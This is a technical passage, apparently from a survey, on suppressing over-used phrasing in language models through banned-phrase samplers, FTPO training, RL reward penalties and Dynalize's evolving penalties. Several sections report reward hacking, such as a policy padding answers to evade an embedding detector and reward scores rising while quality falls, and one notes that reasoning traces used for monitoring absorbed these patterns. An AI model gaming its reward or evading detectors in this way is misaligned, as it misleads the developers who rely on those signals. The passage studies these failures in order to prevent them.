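The outcome depends heavily on both the strength and the min-p threshold. At a strength of 0.3, "Tapestry" would fall to 0.00099 and "Mural" would have half that probability, well above the cutoff for sampling. Lowering the threshold would also keep "Mural" available. At the min-p of 0.01 in the published settings for collecting training data, "Mural" could still be sampled even with a strength of 0.2.

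Paech and colleagues tested whether users could still get a banned phrase on request by asking for 500-word stories that used a given phrase exactly three times. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler suppressed about 90% of listed expressions in ordinary stories and fully allowed them when the prompt asked for them. That is a good result, but the test is easier than the tapestry essay, because quoting a phrase and asking for it three times probably raises the probability of each next word in the phrase to nearly 1. In the tapestry essay, a strength of 0.4 would cut "Tapestry" to a fifth of the probability of "Mural", so the essay could start with murals instead.

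The sampler's main drawback is that it slows generation, because the model has to rewrite everything the sampler deletes. On one Nvidia H100, throughput fell by 69% with 1,000 entries on the list and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases. Few users need a list of 8,000, and the faster version of the sampler checks the text only after each chunk, so it generates words that it then throws away.

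### Training the habit out

Further training can move the suppression into the model's weights, so that it writes at full speed. An early method is unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, devised to stop models from repeating themselves within a text. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For each unwanted token $c$, they added a loss of

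$$-\log(1 - p(c))$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability that the model gives the token. The loss is 2.3 when that probability is 0.9, and only 0.01 when it is 0.01. Welleck and colleagues applied it to tokens that had already appeared in the text, and to repeated sequences in the model's own output. Human evaluators preferred the results to those of the popular sampling methods of the time. A banlist could supply the unwanted tokens instead.

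Used alone, this loss lowers one token's probability without specifying a replacement. Its gradient raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. If "Elara" is a model's most common name for a main character and "Elias" is second, suppressing "Elara" will mostly produce more stories about Elias.

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), the training method in *Antislop*, pairs each rejected token with several replacements. Each time the sampler backtracks, it records a training example with the prompt and the text so far, the token that began the listed expression (rejected), and the alternatives that passed the min-p filter (chosen). In one example the text is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The published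 settings discard examples with fewer than four chosen tokens. This probably helps the trained model keep using "tapestry" where nothing else fits, since those positions produce no training examples.

FTPO works on the logits directly. Let $\Delta_c$ be the logit of a chosen token minus the logit of the rejected one. The first part of the loss pushes each chosen token ahead of the rejected token by a margin $m$:

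$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\left(1 + e^{m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \frac{m - \Delta_c}{m} \text{, limited to between 0 and 1}$$

The default margin is 2. If "Nadia" trails "Elara" by 3, its penalty is 5.0 and its weight is 1. If it leads by 1, the penalty is 1.3 and the weight is 0.5. Once it leads by 2, which makes it about 7 times as probable as "Elara", its weight is zero. When every chosen token has cleared the margin, this part of the loss is zero and no longer changes the model. Paech and colleagues describe the weights as a smooth taper, but the formula divides by their sum, so while any chosen token is short of the margin, the weights mainly direct the pressure towards the tokens that are furthest behind.

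DPO has no such cut-off. Its loss shrinks as the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens grows but never reaches zero, so training continues to widen the gap even after the chosen token has become more likely than the rejected one.

The other two parts of the FTPO loss keep the model's logits close to their original values. The logits of the chosen and rejected tokens can each move by 0.5 without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the square of the excess. For all other tokens in the vocabulary, any movement is penalised, and the penalty on their average squared movement has eight times the weight (0.4 against 0.05). Training can therefore lower the logit for "Elara" and raise the one for "Nadia" without changing the one for "castle" much.

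The tethers use logits because probabilities must add up to 1. If training cuts the probability of "Elara" from 0.9 to 0.1, the other tokens' combined probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, even if their logits don't change. A KL penalty would count those rises as a departure from the original model and could shift unrelated tokens to compensate, whereas a penalty on logits is unaffected by them.

### FTPO compared with DPO

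Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B with both methods on the same examples, though DPO used only one chosen token from each. They stopped each run once the chosen tokens ranked above the rejected token in 85% of examples, then tested the models on 1,000 new writing prompts. In the table, "suppression" is the drop in the frequency of listed expressions. GPT-5 scored writing quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored stories of about 30,000 tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

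| Gemma-3-12B | Suppression | Writing quality | Long stories | Vocabulary diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 entries | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 4,000 entries | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 entries | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 entries | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
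| DPO, 4,000 entries | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 entries | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

With 8,000 entries, DPO lowered Gemma's writing quality by 13 points, its score for long stories by about half and its vocabulary diversity by a quarter. FTPO reduced these measures very little, but its advantage in suppression shrank to two points with a list this long. The MMLU results are less consistent. FTPO with 2,000 entries lost 3.1 points, more than DPO lost with 8,000, and both methods did better with longer lists, which would be surprising if suppression itself caused the losses.

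The comparison also puts DPO at a disadvantage because it stops both methods when the chosen tokens win in 85% of examples. In a separate test with 1,000 entries, DPO's writing quality dropped sharply once that share reached about 40%, whereas FTPO could approach 100% with little harm. Raising DPO's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1.0 prevented most of the damage. DPO then lost less than 1% of its writing quality and still suppressed 74.7% of the listed expressions, while FTPO suppressed 94.4% after training on the same data. FTPO is still the better method, but the gap between two well-tuned runs is much smaller than in the table.

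Paech and colleagues then changed FTPO's safeguards one at a time. In these runs, the default settings gave 84.5% suppression and a quality score of 67.9. Raising the margin from 2 to 16, which in effect disables the cut-off, increased suppression to 98.2% but cut quality to 19.6, as the model fell into repeating single words. Removing the tether on the chosen and rejected tokens gave 94.5% suppression and a quality score of 39.7. Making that tether eight times as strong kept quality at 69.7 but reduced suppression to 55.9%. The two models with the lowest quality had the highest suppression rates, partly because a model that repeats one word has little chance to write any of the listed ones. Suppression rates are therefore hard to interpret without a measure of quality.

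The method also worked on Mistral-Small, suppressing 89.5% of a 1,000-entry list and slightly improving writing quality. Llama-3.3-70B was harder to train because it easily became repetitive. The researchers trained only its output layer, and suppression reached only 66.4%, while writing quality fell by about one point.

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, later applied FTPO to reasoning models that repeat a passage such as "Wait, let me reconsider…" until they reach their length limit. Training on the token that starts each loop cut the share of looping answers from 10.2% to 1.4% in one of the company's models, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. Paech wrote this article too, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it does suggest that the safe amount of training varies. Liquid AI typically stopped when the chosen tokens were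 winning in 35% of examples, and found that longer training often created new loops.

### What the quality and diversity scores measure

No human rated the writing in the *Antislop* experiments. GPT-5 graded each story for spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency of tense and perspective, repetition, and overall quality. Most of these criteria concern defects, so the score is good evidence that DPO and token banning damaged the model, but much weaker evidence about whether readers would enjoy the FTPO stories at least as much as the originals. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites one study in which language models judged writing at close to chance level and another in which they could not reliably detect slop, as such stock phrasing is usually called. Paech and colleagues ask for human raters to repeat the quality tests.

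Human raters would need a precise question. According to *SlopBench* (2026), annotators in an earlier study often disagreed about whether a text was slop. Asking readers which of two stories they prefer might work better than asking them to label a story as slop or not.

A more basic limitation of the diversity index is that it is poor at detecting a model that gives the same answer again and again. The index averages several measures of vocabulary, such as the share of different words in a moving 500-word window and the number of distinct word sequences relative to the length of the text. These detect a model that has lost words, as DPO's did, but a thousand copies of one richly worded story would get practically the same score on the moving-window measure as a single copy.

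Such vocabulary measures can miss a large drop in repeated character names. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, researchers had 20 models write stories under several prompting methods and calculated the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a name. The best method reduced this chance from 7.3% to 0.4% on average, a change that someone reading all the stories would surely notice. Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are different, resembles one component of the *Antislop* index and barely changed, going from 0.976 to 0.970.

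A high diversity score doesn't rule out collapse either. *SlopBench* found that every model it tested was more diverse than the human text used for comparison, although models over-use certain expressions.

The suppression rate is the most direct evidence that FTPO reduces stylistic collapse. FTPO made the listed expressions much rarer across 1,000 prompts, which reduced that part of the model's cross-prompt repetition without shrinking its vocabulary much. Paech and colleagues did not sample the same prompt many times, so their results don't measure within-prompt diversity. They also counted only the listed expressions, so the suppression rate would be just as high if the model had started overusing others.

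### What replaces the banned words

There is some evidence against wholesale substitution. Paech and colleagues compiled a new list of over-used expressions for an FTPO-trained Gemma and found that it was closer to the lists for several human authors than any other model's list was. However, they compared only the rankings of expressions, which don't show how heavily the model used the top-ranked ones. A model with strong new habits of its own would also have an unusual ranking.

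Their software can run several rounds, adding newly over-used expressions to the banlist each time. A comment in the code recommends this for catching slop that "emerges after the initial set is banned". But the settings for the 2,000-entry run kept the list unchanged after the first round. Liquid AI similarly found that fixing one set of loop-starting tokens could expose others that started loops elsewhere, and it also recommends further rounds.

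*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* independently tested an FTPO-trained version of Gemma 3 27B. The chance that two of its characters shared a name was 4.4%, about half the ordinary version's 9.1%. "Tiber" was still the most common name in both, appearing 68 times in about 200 stories by the ordinary model and 47 times in those by the FTPO model. "Elara" fell from second place to outside the top three. "Tiber" may have remained common because it was never on the banlist. The study's prompts asked for stories built around five pictures, and a list built from Reddit prompts could easily miss a name that is common in stories about those pictures.

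The paper presents the FTPO model as an example of new favourites replacing the banned ones. These counts don't show this very clearly, since "Tiber" was already the favourite and became less common. The paper's most striking example, 51 characters called "Fitzwilliam", comes from a run whose prompt also banned the FTPO model's 20 most frequent names. The ordinary Gemma produced 36 Fitzwilliams under a similar ban, so the ban in the prompt is the more likely cause.

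In the same study, FTPO halved the concentration of English sentence openings, measured by their first four words, but left the dominant Spanish opening unchanged. An English-only list would explain this, and developers who serve several languages would need a list for each.

The evidence for substitution is stronger when the ban is in the prompt. The researchers told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names, and the chance of a shared name fell from 7.3% to about 1.6% on average. So an explicit list of forbidden words can work well, though Paech and colleagues warn that such instructions may backfire. A vague instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help. But most of the repetition that remained with the list came from new names, such as "Hemlock" in Gemma's stories. The models also used more invented names, and the share of characters in the English stories whose names appear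 in a US register of real names fell from 52% to 20%. Llama-3.3-70B, which seldom named its characters without the ban, named 78 of them "Zorvath" with it.

The study's best method replaces a fixed list with a running count of the names that the model has used. The model writes a story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each. A program takes the most probable set in which no name accounts for more than 2% of the characters. It therefore rejects a name such as "Kaelen" once that name becomes too common, even if nobody thought to ban it. This method reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4% and used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. Choosing among the five sets by stated probability alone reduced the chance to 0.8%, so most of the gain came without any penalty. The running count matters most for names that the model keeps favouring.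 Without it, "Elara" remained the most common name throughout a run of 209 stories by one Qwen model.

A program can easily swap one name for another without changing the rest of the sentence. Replacing a phrase like "a shimmer of light" may require rewriting the whole sentence, and the researchers have not yet tried their method on phrases.

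## Subtracting a penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning

A developer who controls the reinforcement learning step can discourage over-used expressions while they are still spreading, by subtracting a penalty from each answer's reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, h(x,y)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $h(x,y)$ is the output of a detector that compares the answer with the banlist. The detector may return 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, or a number in between that grows with the answer's similarity to a listed expression. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a hit reduces the reward. The rest of the training stays the same. Answers with a listed expression receive less reward than similar answers without it, so the policy learns to use listed expressions less often.

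FTPO changes the probabilities at the token where a listed expression starts, but this penalty applies to the whole answer. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so penalising one stock phrase also makes the good sentences around it a little less likely. Similar sentences become more likely when they appear in answers without the phrase, so over thousands of rollouts the effects on them roughly cancel, while the penalty always pushes the phrase's own probability down. The penalty is less precise than FTPO, but it can cover habits that have no single starting token, such as asking three questions in one reply.

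### Four kinds of detector

If the banlist contains "voice barely above a whisper", an exact-match detector searches each answer for that string. The detector takes almost no compute, and its behaviour is easy to predict. However, it misses "voice hardly louder than a whisper", and it wrongly flags a story when the user asked for the phrase.

A detector for word forms and patterns reduces words to their dictionary forms or allows gaps between them. It catches "voices barely above whispers" and can find constructions whose words change, such as "not X, but Y". It misses paraphrases that use different words, and a loose pattern also flags ordinary sentences, such as "We're not open on Mondays, but you can order online."

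An embedding detector turns each passage into a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. It could catch "she spoke so softly that he hardly heard her". However, most embedding models measure meaning, and over-use is a matter of wording. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses embedding similarity as a reward because it treats paraphrases as equally valid, but that is a drawback in a penalty. "Let's look at the data" means nearly the same as "Let's delve into the data", so the detector may penalise the plain wording that should replace the stock phrase.

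Ordinary embeddings also respond only weakly to style. Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, tested four embedding models on passages of 500 to 3,000 words from books on the same subject. Average similarity was 0.68 to 0.79 for passages by the same author and 0.62 to 0.74 for passages by different authors. After they fine-tuned one of the models on pairs that reflected authorship, its averages were 0.68 for the same author and 0.27 for different authors. A developer could fine-tune a detector for stock phrasing in a similar way, though spotting one phrase in a paragraph is a different task from telling two novelists apart over several pages.

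A policy can also evade an embedding detector by padding its answers. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) rewarded a model for correct answers to school mathematics problems and for answers whose embeddings differed from one another. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add irrelevant text, which made its answers look varied. When answers also had to be similar to the prompt, the model added text that was superficially related to it. This problem did not appear when a reward model scored the whole response, as in RLHF. Padding could likewise move an answer's embedding away from a listed phrase without removing the phrase. Comparing the banlist with each sentence, instead of with the whole answer, should make padding less useful.

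The fourth detector is a judge, a language model that reads the answer and a written description of the fault. It can take into account that the user asked for the phrase, and it can recognise habits that no word list describes, such as restating the user's message before replying. Its errors are harder to predict because they depend on the wording of the description. A penalty for "overly dramatic prose", for example, might fall on a good ghost story. A judge also uses the most compute of any detector, since another language model has to read every rollout.

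All four share a more basic limitation if they check one answer at a time, because over-use is a pattern across many answers. A single reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, and the detector has no information about whether the other replies open the same way.

### Penalties in published training runs

No published run appears to have used a fixed banlist of stock phrases such as "delve" or "tapestry" as a penalty during RLHF. The closest example is in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model from JetBrains. One version of the model was supposed to give brief answers, but during an early training run it began to think aloud in them, starting sentence after sentence with "Wait". The developers listed words that mark such passages, including "wait", "actually" and "hmm", and reduced the reward of correct answers that contained them, with three levels of reduction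 depending on the number of listed words. They left out tasks where the words had a legitimate place. The idea came from *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), which penalises both reflection and length.

Near the end of training, the average mathematics answer contained 0.6 of the listed words, against 7.3 in a run without the penalty. Much of that drop came from shorter answers. The count per answer fell twelvefold, but the rate per 1,000 characters fell less than fourfold, from 0.75 to 0.21. These figures imply that the average answer shrank from about 9,700 characters to 2,900. The developers wanted shorter answers, but a penalty on the number of stock phrases in a story would also favour shorter stories. Dividing the count by the length would avoid this. The published figures cover only the listed words, so they don't show whether unlisted ones replaced them.

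The Mellum penalty multiplies the reward by a factor instead of subtracting from it. This works when a correct answer always earns a positive reward. Scores from a preference reward model can be negative, and halving a score of −2 would raise it to −1, so subtraction is safer with such a model.

*PEER* (2025) used a similarity penalty without a banlist when training a model to give emotional support. The model's responses grew more repetitive late in training, so *PEER* reduced the reward of any response that closely resembled either the other responses in its group or the earlier conversation. Short responses lost little reward, presumably because they resemble one another anyway. Such a penalty discourages repetition within a single prompt, but it may do little to stop a model from rotating among ten stock openings, since its responses to any one prompt would still look different.

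Companies may use penalties that they haven't described. According to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly acknowledged that the company had adjusted how often ChatGPT uses em dashes, but that doesn't show how it did so. The same study found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the instruction-tuned version wrote none, so later training can remove a habit entirely, whether or not the developers intended this.

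### How a penalty promotes the next phrase

Suppose a policy trained on the reward model alone uses phrase A in 60% of its answers, a near-synonym B in 20%, and other wordings in the other 20%. At the KL-regularised optimum, a penalty multiplies each share by $e^{-\lambda h/\beta}$, and the shares are then rescaled to sum to 100%. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 0.5, a full hit ($h = 1$) multiplies a share by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067. The table shows the results for five detectors.

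| What the detector penalises | A | B | Other wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| A only | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| A in full, B at similarity 0.8 | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| A in full, B at 0.8, all other wordings at 0.6 | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| The same similarities, with a threshold of 0.6 | 2% | 7% | 91% |

Penalising A alone nearly eliminates it, but half of the answers now contain B. The penalty increases B and the other wordings by the same factor, and B becomes the new habit because it was already the most common alternative. Here, a detector that also recognises B reduces both phrases to about 2%.

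That assumes the other wordings have no similarity to A. Suppose instead that half of them, or 10% of the original answers, are harmless but have a similarity of 0.6, perhaps because they describe the same scene. With this detector, they shrink to 4% of the total, whereas with an accurate one they would have grown to 48%. The policy therefore avoids the scene almost as thoroughly as the phrase.

The fourth row is closer to what an ordinary embedding model would produce, since Liu and colleagues measured similarities above 0.6 even between different authors. If every other wording has a similarity of 0.6, everything loses at least 0.3, and this shared loss cancels out. A then keeps 23% of the answers. A threshold restores most of the effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* counts any similarity below a threshold as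 zero and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1. Applied to the penalty with a threshold of 0.6, this leaves A at full weight, reduces B's similarity from 0.8 to 0.5, and removes the penalty on everything else. B keeps 7% of the answers, which may be acceptable in exchange for not penalising harmless text.

These are the shares at the optimum, and a real run may stop well before reaching it. The formula also doesn't apply to the Mellum model, because its developers used no KL term. Without that term, the objective doesn't set how rare a phrase should become, and training keeps making it rarer for as long as answers without it get a higher reward.

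### Why a universal habit is hard to penalise

GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group, so the effect of a penalty depends on how many of them contain a listed phrase. Suppose a group has 16 answers with equal reward-model scores, and the penalty subtracts 0.5 from each answer that contains a listed phrase. If 12 answers contain one, the average deduction is 0.375, so those 12 have an advantage of −0.125 and the other four have +0.375. If only one answer does, its advantage is −0.469. If all 16 do, every advantage is zero and the penalty provides no training signal.

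The version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation has the same pattern. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantages for groups of five answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.45 when four of the five are wrong and −1.79 when it is the only wrong one. Groups whose answers all earn the same reward drop out of training.

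This matters only when an expression is very common. If each answer is an independent draw and 60% of answers contain the expression, the chance that all 16 answers in a group contain it is about 1 in 3,500. At 95% the chance is 44%, and at 99% it is 85%. A penalty therefore works much better if the developer adds it before the habit is nearly universal. Once the habit is universal, the policy needs some answers without it to learn from. For this reason, *RLVP* (2026), which penalises violations on the way to a correct result, starts training with a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour.

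Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, to write social media posts about news articles. They rewarded posts that resembled successful ones on Bluesky and penalised faults such as echoing the prompt. The posts were varied for the first 80 steps, but after about step 100, all eight answers to a prompt were the same bare headline and link.

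The bare headline probably spread because it avoided the penalties, then persisted because a group of eight identical answers produces no gradient to move the policy away from it. Krishnan and Evans conclude instead that the model had learned to treat identical answers as safe because they produce no gradient. But a zero gradient doesn't reward anything, so it can't have made the policy favour identical answers.

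Their remedy penalises answers in a group when their similarity exceeds 0.9. This can help while some answers still differ, but eight identical answers would all lose the same amount of reward. After they added this penalty, the model stopped giving identical answers but began repeating phrases within a single answer, so they added another penalty for repetition.

### Setting the penalty weight

The Bradley-Terry formula converts $\lambda$ into a change in win rate. If two answers are otherwise equal and one loses 0.5 for a listed phrase, its reward becomes that of an answer that would win 38% of comparisons instead of 50%. Two hits lower that to 27%, and four to 12%. A developer can then judge whether a stock phrase makes an answer that much worse.

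The penalty's weight also has to exceed the amount that the expression adds to the reward model's score. If a phrase adds 0.6, a penalty of 0.5 still leaves it with a bonus of 0.1. The reward that favoured "goblin" gave the word a bonus of unpublished size. Rescoring answers with a neutral substitute would show how large the bonus is, for "goblin" or any other expression.

The exact solution gives a starting value for the penalty weight when the aim is to make a phrase rarer without eliminating it. Reducing phrase A from 60% of answers to 5% means dividing its odds by 28.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight is $0.1 \times \ln 28.5$, or about 0.33, if other wordings are not penalised. A frequency threshold can also protect normal use. *REA-RL* (2025) uses one for the opposite purpose, to stop a reasoning model from dropping words such as "wait" and "check". It penalises an answer only if its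 density of these words falls in the lowest 20% of the training data. A banlist penalty could reverse this rule and apply only to answers that use the listed words more often than human writing usually does.

Giving the penalty too much weight lowers quality. *HAPO* (2025) gave a correct answer to a mathematics problem a reward of 1, and tested an added penalty equal to the share of the answer's tokens that belonged to repeated three-token sequences. Subtracting this penalty at full weight reduced accuracy by about 5%, 8% and 9% on three tests. The researchers suspect that the weight was too high and that three-token sequences were too short. A correct solution may well need to repeat the same expression several times. *Emotion-o1* (2025) also penalises repetition, by comparing sentences for shared words and similar embeddings, but gives that penalty the lowest weight of its four reward components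 to protect accuracy.

A policy trained only to minimise the penalty can do so by giving empty answers, which contain no stock phrases. In *RLVP*, task success fell to zero in every run trained with a penalty and no reward for the outcome. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a safeguard for a related objective, a bonus for differing from the other answers in the group. Only answers that pass a quality threshold receive the bonus.

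Several moderate penalties can add up to an excessive one. In Krishnan and Evans's system, a post could lose reward for echoing the prompt, resembling other answers, repeating itself, containing certain patterns or being empty, while positive rewards were typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The model began to echo the prompt and then its own system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every request), because familiar text had become its safest output despite the penalty on echoing. Krishnan and Evans later cut the penalties by 60–75%.

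The published totals are inconsistent. The five listed penalties add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, depending on severity, and the paper gives 0.85 as the maximum in the system that failed. But a few lines later, it reports that the cut reduced the maximum from 2.8 to 0.85. The list most likely shows the reduced penalties, since most of the same values appear among the settings for the later system, and going from 2.8 to 0.85 is a cut of 70%. Even the reduced total exceeds the researchers' own limit for stacked penalties, which is half of typical positive rewards, or 0.4 at most.

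The rule also uses the wrong comparison for GRPO. Adding 10 to every reward would make them all positive without changing any of the advantages, which depend on how much the rewards differ within a group. In a sample that Krishnan and Evans give from early in training, eight rewards ranged from 0.21 to 0.48, so a single penalty of 0.3 would exceed the difference between the best and worst posts. In the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, $\lambda$ cancels if all the answers in a group have equal scores apart from the penalty, so a weight of 0.05 has the same effect as 0.5.

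A floor on the reward can limit how much penalties add up. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), an answer can lose 0.3 if a judge finds that it repeats steps in a loop and 0.5 for missing the required format, but its total never falls below zero. An answer worth 0.6 with both faults ends at 0 instead of −0.2. But all answers at the floor get the same reward, so the policy can't learn which of them is worse.

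### Dynalize: a banlist written during training

A fixed list can't include a habit that emerges later. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a system that updates its list as training proceeds.

Every five training steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 recent rollouts, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their reward-model scores and whether each scored above or below its group's average. It looks for faults in the higher-scoring answers, because the reward model already discourages the lower-scoring ones. If it finds the same fault in answers to at least two prompts, it writes a short description of the fault to use as a new penalty. A second check discards the description if an existing penalty covers it, and each round adds at most one penalty. Active penalties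 stay in a buffer until none of the sampled rollouts trigger them. A smaller model judges every rollout against all the active penalties in a single pass, and 0.5 is subtracted from the rollout's reward for each penalty it triggers. The proposer runs in the background, so it doesn't delay training.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks, for 200 steps each, with 16 rollouts per prompt. In the counselling task, the model wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored the reply. In the writing task, it wrote short stories, which a reward model trained on readers' preferences scored. The researchers measured quality with two separate benchmarks, MindEval, which rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to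 100. In the table, "peak" is the best checkpoint, "end" is the average over steps 150 to 200, and "final" is step 200.

| Training | Peak | End | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the benchmark scores rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept climbing, the usual sign of reward hacking. At the end of training, the reward model gave stories from the run without penalties 12.19 on average and Dynalize's 10.93, although the benchmark scored Dynalize's higher. The fairest comparison is with the peak scores of the runs without penalties, because a developer could stop training there. Dynalize's final scores are higher than those peaks by 0.15 points in counselling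 and 1.9 points in writing, so it does more than prevent the later decline, but this gain is smaller than the gap between the final scores.

GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, so it could have favoured answers that avoided the faults it had described. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the counselling conversations again, and Dynalize's lead at the end was 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 when GLM judged. They report no such check for the stories, and no human ratings for either task.

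#### The habits that spread

The ordinary runs are among the clearest demonstrations of stylistic collapse during training. In the counselling task, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. It grew the same way under Dynalize until step 47, when a penalty for conversational filler that listed "Okay, so" as an example entered the buffer. In the writing task, almost every story from the ordinary run contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. Dynalize's nearest penalty, for raising the stakes to cosmic scale, entered the buffer at step 40.

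The repetition also appeared in the reasoning the model writes before its answer, even though the reward model scored only the answer. In the ordinary writing run, the share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues suggest that rewarded patterns can transfer because the reasoning shapes the answer. This matters for safety as well as style because researchers read these traces to monitor what models are doing.

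The proposer wrote 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. By the end of the ordinary counselling run, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 penalised faults, and the average reply showed over four, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. The largest gain on MindEval was in the category for natural, unformulaic language, where Dynalize ended at 3.66 and the ordinary run at 2.52.

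Some of the penalties overlap despite the check for duplicates. Five of the 20 penalise explanations of techniques or symptoms that the patient didn't ask for. The buffer retired at least two of these quickly, but a reply that triggered three at once would lose 1.5, a milder form of the stacking in *RLNVR*.

The judge reads one reply at a time, so its penalties miss habits that look harmless in a single reply. For example, one penalty targets replies with em dashes between nearly every clause, so a reply with only one dash goes unpunished. Baldo and colleagues print four of Dynalize's counselling replies from step 200, and three contain an em dash. One of those three opens with "Got it", which could easily replace "Okay" as a habitual opening. Four replies are too few to show that either the dash or "Got it" has become a habit. The researchers track "Okay" but don't report which openings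 replaced it.

#### Retraining the reward model instead

Dynalize compensates for flaws in the reward model, but Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct those flaws directly. For each prompt in the counselling task, they took an answer that triggered no penalties and had a reward-model score in the top quarter, and paired it with an answer that triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples and trained a new reward model, which should have learned to prefer the answers without penalties.

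The new model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%), but when it was used for training, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. When the researchers ran Dynalize with the new reward model, the proposer wrote 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the earlier ones. One penalised replies such as "Night." that were too short to be warm, so the new reward model sometimes favoured the opposite fault. However, about half of the 15 closely resemble penalties on the first list, and "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both under the same name. The experiment suggests that new faults emerged and that 15,000 pairs did not fully remove the old ones. Dynalize again kept quality higher than training on the reward model alone.

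#### What Dynalize leaves open

Dynalize can penalise a habit only after it has appeared, and a rare one may take a while to notice. If 2% of answers contain a phrase, the chance that it appears under at least two of the 16 sampled prompts is about 13% per round. If 10% of answers contain it, the chance is 84%. In either case, the proposer still has to recognise the phrase as a fault. A word as rare as "goblin" once was would probably go unnoticed for a long time. Counting words across all 512 rollouts in a batch and comparing the counts with a baseline would take little compute and could reveal such words earlier, but Baldo and colleagues didn't try it.

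The judging takes more compute, because over 200 steps a judge roughly the same size as the policy has to read about 100,000 rollouts. Both experiments were also simple, since each run trained on one kind of task. A multi-turn version of the counselling run, with up to four replies per conversation, gave similar results but still trained only on counselling. The researchers expect training on many tasks at once to produce more complex hacks. A single penalty list could also cause problems in that setting, because a penalty for numbered steps that suits counselling would be wrong for a recipe.

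Baldo and colleagues measured quality far more thoroughly than variety, which is the biggest gap in the evidence for Dynalize as a defence against stylistic collapse. They report the spread of particular patterns, but not how much repeated answers to one prompt differ or how many phrasings the model still uses. Many of the story penalties also concern plots, excessive length or garbled text, so the higher benchmark scores don't show that the prose became more varied.

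## Choosing a diverse set of reference answers

A word penalty discourages particular expressions but gives the policy no examples of what to write instead. Reference answers are examples of good writing that developers can train the policy on or score its outputs against. They counter stylistic collapse only if they are varied.

Each prompt needs several good answers that differ in wording, structure and approach. For a request to explain compound interest, one reference might follow a savings account over ten years, another might start from the formula, and a third might be a dialogue. The references also need to vary across prompts, or the policy may learn to use the same three templates for every question.

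A set of reference answers is not diverse enough if one author wrote them all, even if each answer is excellent. The subjects change from prompt to prompt, but the author's favourite openings and sentence structures recur, so these are the easiest patterns for the policy to learn.

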